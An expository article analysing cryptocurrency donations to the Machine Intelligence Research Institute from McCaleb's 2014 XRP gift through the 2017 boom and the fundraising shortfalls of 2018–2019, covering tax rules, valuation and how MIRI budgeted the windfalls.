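# Cryptocurrency donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the booms of 2017 and 2021

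## MIRI and its first large cryptocurrency gift

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger from artificial intelligence more capable than people. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum. It took its present name in 2013. Until about 2022 it mainly did technical research, which MIRI describes as an attempt to make it possible to build such AI without a catastrophe. Much of this research was mathematics, for example on how a machine should make decisions or model a world that includes it.

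Since then MIRI has mostly tried to warn people about superintelligence. Its leaders believe that if anyone builds one with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die, and they want an international agreement to halt the work. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made that case to the general public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI has a communications team of about seven people and a governance team that drafts treaty language and talks to policymakers. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million in each year from 2019 to 2024, and about $7.1 million in 2025, a rate at which a $1 million gift pays for about seven weeks.

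Several of MIRI's largest gifts have come from people who grew rich on cryptocurrency. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists the twelve donors who have each given at least $500,000. Five of them made their names or their money in cryptocurrency: Vitalik Buterin, who invented the Ethereum network; Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple payment system; and three anonymous investors in ether, Ethereum's currency. Their gifts tended to come when prices were high, above all in the booms of 2017 and 2021, which makes such money hard to budget around. These donors may have chosen MIRI because they shared its view of the danger from AI, or because they belonged to, or knew people in, the circles around it. McCaleb's gift came first, in the winter of 2013–14, and MIRI published enough about it to show how such a gift works.

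### How a gift of tokens works

The donor sends coins or tokens to a ledger address that the charity controls. The charity then owns an asset whose dollar price can change a good deal in a week, so the gift has to be valued at a specific time. The IRS, the US tax agency, uses the market price at the date and time when the ledger records the transfer. To claim a deduction for a gift of $250 or more, the donor needs a written acknowledgment from the charity. Above $5,000, the donor also needs a qualified appraisal, and the charity signs a form to confirm that it received the property. The signature does not mean that the charity agrees with the appraised value.

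The appraisal rule seems odd for an asset with a public price, and donors have broken it by mistake. Journal of Accountancy's *Qualified appraisal required for charitable contributions of cryptoassets* describes a hypothetical taxpayer who claimed a $10,000 deduction based on the price listed on her exchange. IRS staff advised denying the deduction.

The charity can then sell the tokens for dollars at once, sell them gradually, or hold them. If it sells within three years of receiving them, it has to report the sale to the IRS and send the donor a copy of the report. The donor's deduction stays at the tokens' value on the day of the gift, and any later change in price is the charity's gain or loss.

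Ether prices from 2024 and 2025 illustrate how much that can matter. The two July prices below come from *Coinbase Ethereum*, a data series on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database, and the two August prices come from YCharts' *Ethereum Price*. The last column shows the value of an invented gift of 300 ether at each price.

| Date | Price of one ether | Value of 300 ether |
|---|---|---|
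| 22 July 2024 | $3,441 | $1.03 million |
| 26 July 2024 | $3,274 | $0.98 million |
| 7 August 2024 | $2,456 | $0.74 million |
| 7 August 2025 | $3,684 | $1.11 million |

A charity that received the 300 ether on 26 July 2024 and waited twelve days to sell would have lost a quarter of the gift's value. If it had waited another year after that, the ether would have been worth more than when it arrived. During the first two weeks, its staff would have had no way to tell whether a loss or a gain was coming.

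### The tax rule, with an example

US law treats cryptocurrency as property, like shares. Someone who gives it to a charity doesn't owe the tax on the gain that they would owe if they sold it, and they can usually deduct its full market value from taxable income if they have held it for more than a year. The IRS applied this rule to gifts before 2025 and repeats it for later gifts in its *Frequently asked questions on digital asset transactions*.

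Suppose a donor bought a coin for $10 some years ago and it now trades at $1,000. Suppose also that the donor pays 20% tax on capital gains and 37% on income, though the real rates depend on the donor and the year.

If she sells first, her gain is $990 and she owes $198 on it, which leaves $802 to give. Deducting $802 saves her about $297 in income tax. If she sends the coin itself, she owes nothing on the gain, the charity gets an asset worth $1,000, and her deduction saves her $370. Sending the coin therefore leaves the charity $198 better off and her $73 better off, both at the Treasury's expense.

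Another way to put it is to ask what each dollar of charity costs her, compared with selling the coin and keeping the $802. Sending the coin costs her $802 minus $370, or $432, and moves $1,000. That is 43 cents on the dollar. Selling first and giving the cash costs 63 cents on the dollar. In general, if *i* is the income tax rate, *g* the capital gains rate, *b* the price she paid and *p* the price now, a dollar given in coins costs her

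1 − *i* − *g*(1 − *b*/*p*).

A donor who has held the coin for a year or less can deduct only the lower of the purchase price and the market value, here $10, which saves $3.70 in tax. According to National Law Review's *Benefits Donating Cryptocurrency and Digital Assets*, the deduction is also available only to donors who itemize (list their deductions one by one on the tax return), and it is capped at a share of the donor's income. These tax benefits matter only to people who pay US tax.

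### Why gifts follow prices

The obvious reason to give at a price peak is that the donor is richer. Someone whose coins have risen tenfold can give away a tenth of them and still have nine times what they started with.

A boom also increases the number of people who might make large gifts. Suppose that people consider six-figure gifts only once they have $10 million. A tenfold rise in the price would bring everyone who held between $1 million and $10 million up to that threshold. Small fortunes are far more common than large ones, so the number of potential large donors may grow much faster than any one donor's fortune. For a charity like MIRI, which depends on a few people, this could well matter more than the first effect.

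The tax saving also grows in dollars as the gain grows, as charities and their advisers often stress, but this explains less about the timing of gifts than it might seem. Under the formula above, a donor who paid $10 for a coin gives at a net cost of 53 cents per dollar when the coin is worth $20, 45 cents when it is worth $100, and 43 cents at both $500 and $1,000. Someone who bought very early therefore has nearly the whole advantage long before the peak. The tax rule explains well why such donors give coins instead of cash. It explains their choice of year mainly through the ceiling on deductions, because a holder who sells other coins in a boom has a large taxable income that year and so has room for a large deduction.

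Figures from Fidelity Charitable, a very large sponsor of donor-advised funds, provide a rough check. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor contributes money or assets, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends which charities should receive the money. CoinDesk (2021) reported the totals below for 2017 to 2020. The 2016 total is calculated from the tenfold rise described in Fortune's *Bitcoin charity donations soared 10 fold last year Fidelity says* (2018), and the 2023 total from the fourteenfold rise in Fidelity's *2025 Giving Report* (2025). The last two totals come from Fidelity Charitable's *2026 Giving Report* (2026).

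| Year | Cryptocurrency given to Fidelity Charitable |
|---|---|
| 2016 | about $7 million |
| 2017 | $69 million |
| 2018 | $30 million |
| 2019 | $13 million |
| 2020 | $28 million |
| 2023 | about $56 million |
| 2024 | $787 million |
| 2025 | $326 million |

Fidelity Charitable puts the total since 2015 at $1.6 billion. The years in the table add up to about $1.3 billion, and most of the remaining few hundred million dollars is from 2021 and 2022.

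The pattern up to 2020 is clear. Donations rose tenfold in the boom year, fell for two years, then recovered. The Giving Block's *10 Days of Cryptocurrency Donations*, a blog series by a company that processes such gifts, quotes a Fidelity Charitable representative who said that donations rise with the value of the currencies. The Block's *Fidelity Charitable received $28 million in crypto donations in 2020* (2021) reports that Fidelity Charitable attributed the recovery to soaring prices at the end of 2020, which left many holders with large gains.

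The year 2025 does not fit the pattern well. Ether was 50% higher in August 2025 than a year earlier, yet cryptocurrency gifts to Fidelity Charitable fell by almost 60% over the year. But NonProfit PRO's *Crypto Giving Hits $100M* reports that The Giving Block processed more than $100 million in 2025, its largest annual total so far. One August price is a poor measure of a whole year, and a few very large gifts in 2024 could have caused the drop. Still, the link between price and giving looks loose except at the extremes, and a charity that forecast its income from prices would have got 2025 wrong.

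A donor-advised fund also spreads the money from a boom over time. According to Fidelity Charitable's own analysis, charities receive about 42% of a contribution within a year and 73% within five years. A charity that takes tokens directly receives the whole gift on one day, at that day's price, and has to spread the money out itself.

Cryptocurrency prices can explain when the money became available, but they explain very little about why a newly rich holder would pick MIRI over any other charity.

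### Jed McCaleb's XRP

MIRI knew early about the link between cryptocurrency donations and prices. In its appeal for donations at the end of 2013, *MIRI's Winter 2013 Matching Challenge*, MIRI said it accepted bitcoin and XRP, the currency of the Ripple network, and mentioned that both had recently jumped in value. Bitcoin was the largest cryptocurrency at the time and XRP the second largest.

McCaleb had created Ripple. Before that he had written eDonkey2000, a file-sharing program, and turned a site for trading game cards into Mt. Gox, the first exchange where people could swap bitcoin for dollars. By the time of the gift he had left his main role at Ripple Labs, the company behind Ripple, but was still a director.

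News of the gift came in January 2014. In CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, said he had decided in late 2013 that MIRI should accept XRP and had written to McCaleb for advice. McCaleb replied, "Actually, I was thinking of making an XRP donation to you guys." Muehlhauser said he had not known until then that McCaleb was a fan of MIRI's research.

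That is weak evidence of McCaleb's motive, and it comes from the man who received the money. CoinDesk adds that McCaleb was known to be interested in AI research and in the technological singularity (the idea that machines will at some point improve themselves beyond human understanding), but the article doesn't quote him on why he gave. He had the gift in mind before MIRI asked him for anything, which suggests that he was interested in the subject and not just doing an acquaintance a favour. "Fan" could describe someone who thought AI was likely to kill people or someone who simply liked the mathematics.

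MIRI said at the time that the donation was hard to value, but that at the exchange rate on the day it was the largest single gift in its history. A few months later, in MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), Muehlhauser put it at $525,000 on that basis. MIRI's announcement did not give the number of XRP. At the price of about $0.02 that CoinDesk quoted in January, $525,000 would be roughly 26 million XRP. The price had moved a lot around the time of the gift, so the true number could be well above or below that.

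McCaleb's XRP made up 33% of the roughly $1.57 million that MIRI raised in the twelve months from March 2013, excluding gifts in kind. Muehlhauser reported that funding had grown by about 75% on the year before, but warned that the two years were hard to compare because MIRI had sold its annual conference and spun off a sister organisation in between. Taken at face value, 75% growth implies that MIRI raised about $900,000 the previous year. McCaleb's gift would then account for more than three-quarters of the increase, and without it funding would have grown by about 16%.

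MIRI still planned around the higher figure. It said that the gift and its recent fundraiser should let it start hiring a full-time team for "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for AI that stays safe for humanity as it improves itself. By the spring it had three full-time researchers on the subject. For the following year Muehlhauser set a fundraising goal of $1.7 million, slightly more than the total that the XRP had helped to produce, and said there was a substantial probability of missing it. A charity that hires staff with a windfall has to keep paying their salaries, though it can't count on another such gift.

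### Selling early

MIRI now held more XRP than it thought sensible in a diversified portfolio. Muehlhauser told CoinDesk that it would convert some into dollars and bitcoin, keep a significant part as an investment, and sell some to supporters. To reach those buyers, MIRI published an appeal headed "Want to help MIRI by investing in XRP?", which included an introduction to Ripple and the email address of Malo Bourgon, now MIRI's chief executive.

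MIRI's offer to sell XRP to supporters was slightly uncomfortable. MIRI wanted to hold less XRP because the price was risky, and any supporter who bought some took on that risk. MIRI also said it hoped to increase the number of Ripple users, which was in the interest of the donor and his company. But it said openly in the post that it had too much XRP, so readers could see why it was selling.

By 27 March 2014 MIRI had sold about a quarter of the XRP for about $227,000. That quarter had been worth about $131,000 on the day the gift arrived, so MIRI's average sale price was about 70% higher than the price that day. XRP was still trading above its price at the time of the gift, and Muehlhauser thought it quite plausible that the whole donation would yield its headline value of $525,000 or more.

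If MIRI had sold everything at that average price, it would have had about $908,000. If it had kept the other three-quarters and the price had fallen to a tenth of its level at the time of the gift, it would have ended with about $266,000, half the headline figure. MIRI had to consider both outcomes in the spring of 2014, with an income of $1.57 million and a research team to pay, so the sales look prudent.

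A later CoinDesk price ticker, from a day when bitcoin stood at about $109,000, listed XRP at $2.29, more than a hundred times its January 2014 price. At that price, the estimated gift of 26 million XRP would be worth about $60 million, more than eight years of MIRI's spending at the 2025 rate. MIRI almost certainly did not keep the XRP that long, since it expected to end 2025 with $10 million in reserves, about a sixth of that amount.

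MIRI had good reason to sell the tokens early. In 2014 nobody could know that XRP would rise a hundredfold, and a policy of holding every donated token would also have meant holding those that became worthless. Selling early narrows the range of outcomes but gives up the occasional enormous gain. An investor with money to spare might reasonably choose to hold, but MIRI was hiring mathematicians and needed to know that it could pay them.

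McCaleb sold XRP gradually for years. According to The Block's *Ripple co-founder Jed McCaleb has sold over $175 million worth of XRP* (2020), a 2014 agreement let him sell fixed amounts, and a 2016 revision tied his sales to a percentage of the average daily trading volume. In one week in the spring of 2020 he was selling 2.1 million XRP a day. At that pace, his gift to MIRI, if it was about 26 million XRP, equalled twelve or thirteen days of sales. The gift made up a third of MIRI's income for a year, but its value when he gave it was only about 0.3% of what he made from selling XRP between early 2016 and May 2020.

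He has supported MIRI since, though perhaps not by much. The April 2026 version of MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists his total as $773,137 and places him among the donors who have given at least $500 in the past five years. That total is about $248,000 more than the XRP was worth on the day he gave it, but it includes any matching funds his gifts brought in. Peter Thiel, the investor who backed the matching offer of winter 2013, gave $250,000 that year. The two sums are close enough to suggest that most of the difference is Thiel's money, but MIRI's list gives only the total.

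## The gifts of 2017 and the growth they paid for

MIRI's income did not rise steadily after McCaleb's gift of XRP. In 2015 MIRI raised $1.58 million, almost exactly as much as in the year of the gift, and for most of 2016 it was short of money. Its autumn fundraiser that year brought in $589,248 against a target of $750,000, and MIRI (2016) told donors that it was "still fairly funding-constrained". In November, MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) put revenue for the year at $1.73 million, too little to cover expenses. That sum included $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Donations in the last weeks of the year lifted the total to $2.29 million.

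MIRI was planning to grow before it received any large cryptocurrency gift. According to its *2017 Updates and Strategy*, published in April 2017, it expected to spend about $2.25 million that year, up from $1.75 million. It also wanted to start new lines of research that needed software engineers as well as mathematicians.

### A surprise in May and a record December

On 30 May 2017 an investor in ether gave MIRI $1.01 million. The gift came as a surprise, according to MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017), and the *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) describes it as the largest donation MIRI had received. It equalled about 45% of what MIRI had planned to spend that year.

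The donor is anonymous, and MIRI has published very little about them, but it counts the gift among its support from outside the United States. The donor may therefore not have benefited from the US tax deduction, in which case the saving described earlier can't explain why they gave ether. The same person made a much larger gift in 2021, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021).

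In October MIRI received the first $1.25 million of a larger Open Philanthropy grant. When it opened its annual fundraiser in December, it had already raised about $3.16 million, more than its $3 million goal for the year. Fortune reported that Bitcoin rose from $1,000 in January to nearly $20,000 by the end of the year.

The fundraiser had three targets, the highest being $1.25 million. Two weeks in, 137 donors had given $697,638, and 76% of that was cryptocurrency, according to MIRI's *End-of-the-year matching challenge!* (2017). More than half of the money came from Christian Calderon, who gave $367,575 in bitcoin. Marius van Voorden gave $59,251. MIRI described Calderon as "a cryptocurrency enthusiast" and van Voorden as an early bitcoin investor.

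These descriptions suggest where the two men's money came from, but not why they chose MIRI. In April 2026, MIRI's list of contributors put Calderon's lifetime total at $367,574, a dollar below the value of his December gift, so he seems to have given only once, near the top of the market. His gift was a clear windfall, since MIRI had no earlier donations from him from which to predict it. Van Voorden's total was $71,461, so he gave about $12,000 at other times. Neither has given as much as $500 in the past five years.

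The fourth large sum of the year also came in bitcoin, but from a professional poker player, Dan Smith, and his two partners, the brothers Tom and Martin Crowley. Smith had begun some years earlier by offering to match up to $25,000 of donations to an animal charity. MIRI called all three men professional poker players, but Card Player's *Poker Pro Dan Smith Raises $1.7M In Charity Drive* describes the Crowleys as stars of daily fantasy sports, in which people bet on how well real athletes will play. It also reports that each brother had put about half a million dollars into the previous year's drive.

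In 2017 the three worked with Raising for Effective Giving, a group that raises money for charity among poker players. They promised to match donations to ten organisations dollar for dollar, first up to $1 million in total and later up to $2 million. Donors could give through the drive's website, or give directly to a charity and email the receipt. MIRI's share of the match was capped at $300,000, which its supporters reached within two weeks. According to Card Player, the drive raised more than $4.5 million from over 700 donors.

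MIRI was the only one of the ten that worked on global catastrophes. The others included the Against Malaria Foundation, the Good Food Institute and three groups that work on bail and criminal justice. Smith had said that the Crowleys "really epitomize the effective altruism movement", which tries to find where a donation does the most good. The list fits donors who came across MIRI through that movement. It fits less well with the view that AI will probably kill everyone, since people who held that view would seem to have little reason to support bail funds. But a match is partly a way to attract other donors, and a varied list attracts more of them, so the choice of charities is weaker evidence of the three men's own priorities than a personal gift would be.

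MIRI reported that the fundraiser raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors, twice its top target. About $1.8 million arrived after the middle of the month, including a large gift of ether from Vitalik Buterin near the end. Cryptocurrency made up 66% of the total. Mid-sized gifts also mattered, with 42 donors who gave between $5,000 and $50,000 contributing $631,595, an average of about $15,000 each.

### Four gifts in a total of $5.8 million

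In 2017 MIRI raised $5,849,500, more than 2.5 times its 2016 total. It reported that about 42% of this was in cryptocurrency and listed the four largest gifts.

| Gift | Currency | Value | Share of the year's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous investor, May | Ether | $1,010,000 | 17.3% |
| Vitalik Buterin, December | Ether | $764,970 | 13.1% |
| Christian Calderon, December | Bitcoin | $367,575 | 6.3% |
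| Dan Smith and the Crowleys, December | Bitcoin | $295,899 | 5.1% |
| All four | | $2,438,444 | 41.7% |

MIRI had 745 contributors in 2017, and four gifts account for nearly all of the 42%. If the 42% is exact, it comes to about $2,457,000. That leaves about $18,000 for all other cryptocurrency gifts that year combined, less than a third of what Van Voorden alone gave.

The figure for December doesn't fit either. If 66% of the fundraiser was cryptocurrency, that is about $1.65 million. Adding the $1.01 million from May gives $2.66 million, or 45.5% of the year's total, even if MIRI received no other cryptocurrency between January and November. That is about $200,000 more than a 42% share would be. MIRI's December count included matching funds it had not yet received, but the match fell only about $4,000 short of the promised $300,000, so that explains very little of the gap. MIRI also warned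 that its tallies might differ slightly from its audited accounts. A range of 42% to 46% seems fair.

MIRI points out that it would have had a good year without any of this. Leaving out cryptocurrency, it raised about $3.4 million, 1.5 times its total for 2016. (At the higher share the sum is $3.2 million, and the multiple about 1.4.)

Most of the increase in dollar donations came from institutions. Open Philanthropy gave $1.25 million in 2017, up from $500,000 in 2016, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports work on threats to human survival, gave $200,000. Other dollar donations rose roughly 8%, from $1.79 million to about $1.94 million. These figures probably understate how much MIRI's regular supporters gave, since some who sent dollars in 2016 may have sent coins in 2017, when they had large gains and a tax reason to do so. MIRI also had 38% more contributors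 than in 2016, and the number grew at every size of gift. Still, the jump in total donations from $2.29 million to $5.85 million came mostly from a few donors, and MIRI compared the year with 2013, when a third of its money came from McCaleb.

### A rule for surprise gifts

Before most of the money arrived, MIRI said it did not expect giving at this level to last. To set the three targets for its December fundraiser, MIRI (2017) assumed that December would bring in about a third of what donors would give between then and the start of 2019. It counted the grants it expected but left out large, unexpected one-time gifts, because it thought it "unwise to bank on unpredictable windfalls".

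MIRI also wanted a longer runway, the time its reserves would last at the planned rate of spending. It raised its target from one year to a year and a half, citing its larger size.

The published numbers are enough to roughly reproduce the middle target, which was $850,000 and would pay for MIRI's full two-year growth plan:

- MIRI planned to spend $3.5 million in 2019, so a runway of eighteen months meant entering that year with $5.25 million.
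- It expected its reserves and Open Philanthropy's next payment to cover about nine months, or $2.6 million.
- Donors therefore had to supply the other $2.6 million or so by the start of 2019. A third of that, the part due in December, is about $875,000.

Instead, MIRI received $2.5 million in one month, nearly everything that the plan required from donors over the following thirteen.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what would have happened without the boom. The December fundraiser brought in about $850,000 apart from cryptocurrency, almost exactly the middle target. By MIRI's own standard, that would have been enough for its two-year plan without any cryptocurrency that month.

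The May gift complicates this, because it was already in MIRI's reserves by December and the plan relied on it. If MIRI still held all of that $1.01 million, then without it MIRI would have needed about $3.6 million from donors, and the middle target would have been about $1.2 million. The $850,000 would have fallen well short of that target. But if MIRI had kept its old goal of a one-year runway, it could have afforded the plan without the gift, with reserves for about fourteen months. These sums assume that the cryptocurrency donors would otherwise have given nothing, which is probably too pessimistic. On this evidence, MIRI could have attempted the plan without the boom, but with smaller reserves.

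MIRI was open about its strong finances. It told long-time supporters that this might be a better year than usual to fund other projects, though it added that it knew of no better use for an extra dollar than MIRI. Few charities suggest giving elsewhere in an appeal. Windfalls can also reduce regular giving, since donors who see a charity's reserves fill up may reasonably take their money elsewhere.

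The rule kept surprise gifts out of the income forecast, but it did not limit how fast MIRI could spend them once they arrived.

### What MIRI spent in 2018

The money hardly affected spending in 2017. MIRI spent just under $2.1 million that year, less than the $2.25 million it had planned in April, largely because researchers on one of its projects left. It took in about $3.75 million more than it spent.

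MIRI had planned to spend $2.8 million in 2018 but spent just over $3.75 million, 34% more than planned and nearly 80% more than in 2017. The surplus from 2017 would have covered all of 2018's spending without new donations.

MIRI spent the largest part of the extra money on recruiting. In 2018 it ran eight workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, where programmers spent several days, all expenses paid, on the dangers of AI and techniques for clear reasoning. The first, in February, was a trial of the format. One participant joined MIRI full-time, four became interns, and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. Several others went to work for other AI safety organisations.

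MIRI also spent about $170,000 on internships for nine research interns, who stayed an average of two and a half months, or roughly $7,500 per intern per month. It was competing with technology companies for people with engineering skills, and reported that it would have struggled to get many of the interns at lower pay. It made formal job offers to two of the nine.

MIRI spent about $300,000 on a new office. The landlord of the best space it could find in Berkeley wanted a tenant from 1 November 2018, two months before MIRI could move in, and MIRI also had to pay to rebuild the open layout. MIRI wrote that it would almost certainly have ended up somewhere much worse on its original budget.

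MIRI also raised the pay of some employees who had earlier asked for low salaries to keep its costs down. MIRI (2018) said it had become more willing to offer competitive salaries to senior technical people, such as Edward Kmett, a well-known developer in the Haskell programming language, whom it hired that autumn. Legal fees for visas made up some of the rest.

MIRI also attributes part of the overrun to $54,000 in grants to two people retraining to work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $150,000 specifically for this purpose, so the grants don't belong with the other items. Without them, the overrun is about $900,000. The internships and the office account for a little over half of that, and the workshops, salaries, visas and smaller items account for the rest.

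Much less of the money went to new researchers than one might expect. In December 2017 MIRI planned to hire about ten within two years. By the end of 2018 it had added three, and it thought the total would most likely reach six to eight by the end of 2019. Spending was still a third over plan, because MIRI could pay for more researchers than it could find and spent the surplus on recruiting and on making itself a better place to work. Whether that was a good use of $900,000 depends mostly on the workshops. By then they had produced one hire, some promising candidates and a benefit to other organisations that can't be measured from MIRI's accounts.

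### Growth that was already planned

Much of MIRI's change into a larger organisation began before the cryptocurrency boom. As early as 2015, MIRI had discussed running several research programmes at the same time once it could support a larger team. It announced the new lines of research and its search for engineers a month before the gift of May 2017.

One reason MIRI gave in April was that its senior staff had come to think artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, might arrive sooner than they had believed. They cited growing investment in the field and the success of AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human players at the board game Go. On average, MIRI's researchers now thought it moderately more likely that such a machine would exist before 2035. This made them keener to try new approaches quickly. The new work also suited a larger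 team, because new engineers did not have to share MIRI's taste in research problems as closely.

The goal of ten hires is a less clear case. MIRI published it at the start of the December fundraiser, before that month's gifts but after the surprise gift in May and Open Philanthropy's increase in October. MIRI partly credited the year's large gifts for its ability to expand quickly. Open Philanthropy had increased its support chiefly because of an outside expert's very positive review of some of MIRI's mathematics, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017). Its $1.25 million was larger than the May gift, and MIRI could expect the same amount in each of the next two years, which made it a much better basis for hiring than a single gift of ether.

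Before 2017, MIRI had already planned to grow slowly until it spent $3 million to $4 million a year, and then to stay at that level with 13 to 17 research staff. Its spending in 2018 fell within that range. Late that year, MIRI expected to spend about $3.5 million in 2018, which it said was the amount it had tentatively planned for 2019. By that measure, the extra money brought its growth forward by about a year.

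The overrun of $900,000 is therefore the best estimate of what the windfall caused, though it is probably somewhat too high. The budget of $2.8 million already included Open Philanthropy's grant, so the grant can't explain why MIRI exceeded it. The dollars received in December were about what the plan needed, so nearly all of the unexpected money from 2017 was cryptocurrency. MIRI itself wrote that it had turned the "bonus" support of 2017 into a wider recruiting effort. But it also gave some of the credit to donors who kept giving generously in 2018, and it might have overspent on an office during a hiring drive anyway. The overrun equals a little more than a third of the $2.4 million from the four large gifts. The rest of that money went towards spending that MIRI had already planned, or stayed in its reserves.

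In September, MIRI (2018) told supporters that their gifts had put it in an excellent position to carry out its "most ambitious growth plans". Some of the spending, such as the renovation, was a one-time expense, but the higher salaries would recur every year. In November it estimated that it would spend $4.8 million in 2019, excluding one-off costs such as further moves. A year earlier, before most of the December gifts arrived, it had estimated $3.5 million for 2019.

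## The fall in prices and the shortfall of 2018 and 2019

Cryptocurrency prices fell in 2018, but MIRI still raised just over $5.1 million, 12% less than in 2017 and more than twice its total for 2016. According to MIRI, cryptocurrency donations fell by about $1.2 million, from 42% of contributions to 23%. Nearly all the cryptocurrency MIRI received that year came from one person.

### Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2

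In September 2018 MIRI announced a gift of $1.02 million from "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2", a donor based in Canada. MIRI's *September 2018 Newsletter* (2018) describes the gift as a surprise. It was the largest single donation MIRI had received from an individual, slightly larger than the gift of May 2017, and it provided 20% of the year's income.

The money came through RC Forward, a service that gives Canadians a tax receipt for donations to charities abroad. Rethink Charity, an effective altruism organisation, had launched it in the autumn of 2017. MIRI did not date the gift, but Rethink Charity's *Donor Briefing 06/2018* (2018) describes it as "recently processed", so the donor probably gave in the spring, a few months after the market peak.

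MIRI almost certainly counted the gift as cryptocurrency. Rethink Charity describes it as a cryptocurrency gift worth 1,334,506 Canadian dollars. The 23% share comes to about $1.17 million, and the gift accounts for most of that. MIRI's tax return for 2018, reproduced in Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, lists only $208,943 in non-cash gifts, so the $1.17 million can't have come from other donors' cryptocurrency. The Canadian gift is missing from that line, presumably because an intermediary sold the coins and sent MIRI dollars.

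All other cryptocurrency donors therefore gave about $150,000 in 2018. In 2017, cryptocurrency gifts other than the four largest had totaled between $18,000 and $220,000, depending on which of MIRI's percentages is right. Small cryptocurrency gifts may not have fallen at all. The total fell because MIRI received one large gift instead of four.

The same donor gave even more, about 1.58 million Canadian dollars, to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. Splitting donations this way seems more typical of someone who follows effective altruism's recommendations than of someone who thinks AI will soon kill everyone, though someone who believed the latter might also give to both if they had enough doubt.

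MIRI has published conflicting accounts of whether this donor came back. When MIRI announced a much larger gift in 2021, it identified the donor as the investor who gave $1.01 million in 2017. But the list of top contributors on its finances page credits one investor with gifts in "2018 and 2021" and a different one with the gift in 2017. The 2017 and 2018 gifts differed by only about $10,000, so MIRI could easily have confused them in either place.

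### The December that beat its target

MIRI's year-end fundraiser in 2018 raised $951,817 from 348 donors, down from $2.5 million the year before. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* says about 6% of this, or $57,000, came from holders of cryptocurrency, which presumably includes some ether from a matching campaign run by WeTrust. Cryptocurrency holders had given about $1.65 million in December 2017. Buterin and Calderon gave $1.13 million of that between them, and no cryptocurrency holder gave a comparable amount in the 2018 fundraiser.

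Cryptocurrency explains about five-sixths of the total fall, but MIRI's ordinary supporters also gave less. Donations in dollars seem to have risen slightly, from about $850,000 to $895,000, but the second figure appears to include money from the poker players. Their matching money came in bitcoin in 2017, while their $229,000 in 2018 is too large to fit within the 6% given in cryptocurrency. Without the poker money in either year, other donations fell from about $850,000 to $670,000, or by roughly a fifth.

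Even so, the fundraiser comfortably beat its main target of $500,000. MIRI had based that target on its rule of raising enough each year to pay for the next year's ordinary spending. It expected to spend $4.8 million in 2019 and had raised about $4.3 million by late November.

That $4.3 million included the gift from Canada. Without it, MIRI would have needed about $1.5 million from the fundraiser and would have fallen more than a third short of that amount. A year earlier, MIRI had refused to count on future surprise gifts. Under the new rule, it could use a surprise gift it had already received to support a budget that it would have to fund again the following year.

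### Why the 2019 fundraiser fell short

In December 2019 MIRI asked for $1 million and raised $601,120. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* lists possible causes of the shortfall, starting with the price of cryptocurrency, especially ether, which was much lower than in 2017. Some donors had told MIRI they were waiting for ether's price to rise before giving again.

Waiting makes sense for a donor who wants to give a fixed dollar amount, because they can give fewer coins if the price rises. It is awkward for the charity, which has to pay its staff in the meantime. A donor who was sure ether would rise could instead have given the coins at once and asked MIRI to hold them, but MIRI would then have carried the risk that the price would fall.

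MIRI listed seven other possible causes and said it did not know how much each one mattered:

- It published little of its research. Some donors disagreed with this policy, and others felt they couldn't judge the work.
- Changes to US tax deductions in 2018 had led some supporters to adjust the size and timing of their gifts.
- It took part in only one matching campaign of the kind that brings in money it would not otherwise get, down from three in 2018.
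- Its budget had grown so much that donors might expect an extra dollar to achieve less.
- Between one and four large donors strongly affect each fundraiser, and many of them give once or irregularly. This time nobody gave more than $100,000, and only two gifts exceeded $50,000.
- Some supporters who had been earning money in order to donate it had switched to working directly on the problems they cared about.
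- MIRI had tended to advise supporters to give sooner rather than later, which may have pulled donations forward into 2017 and 2018.

The price of ether can't explain much of the fall in donations between 2018 and 2019. Cryptocurrency had already shrunk to about $57,000 of the 2018 fundraiser, so losing all of it would account for only a sixth of the $351,000 decline the next year. The waiting donors help explain why giving had not returned to its 2017 level, and one or two of them might have closed the gap to $1 million.

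Matching explains far more of the shortfall. Matching money made up about 37% of the 2018 fundraiser, or about $350,000, of which the poker drive supplied $229,000. The one matching campaign left in 2019 was Facebook's, which supplied $45,915. Excluding matching money, supporters gave about $600,000 in 2018 and at most $555,000 in 2019, or perhaps $490,000 if employers matched as much as they had the year before. Supporters' own giving therefore fell by roughly 7% to 18%, while the fundraiser's total fell by 37%.

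MIRI suggested that fewer matches might have made giving less attractive to some supporters, but losing the matching money itself probably had a larger effect. That loss overlaps with the shortage of large donors, since a match is a large gift with a condition attached. MIRI had particularly thanked the poker player Aaron Merchak and Martin Crowley for matching donations to it in 2018.

The effect of keeping research private is harder to assess. MIRI adopted this policy partly out of concern that some of its results might help people build more powerful AI, and explained it publicly in November 2018. Donors had little time to react by that December, but by December 2019 they had gone a year with little new research to read. The published reports were not very encouraging either. Scott Garrabrant, who led part of the research, rated the published progress of 2018 below his own predictions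 in three of five areas, though MIRI noted that it had kept more work private than he expected. Soares wrote in MIRI (2019) that progress that year had also been slower than expected.

Several donors complained to MIRI about the policy, so it probably lost MIRI some donations. But supporters' own giving fell by only about $45,000 to $110,000, and most of the other possible causes would account for part of that fall too. The tax changes and the advice to give early fit the fall from 2017 to 2018 better than the policy does. Separating the effect of secrecy from that of career changes or doubts about a larger MIRI would require finding out who stopped giving and asking them why. The policy may also have put off new donors, who would not appear in these totals.

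### Salaries come due every year

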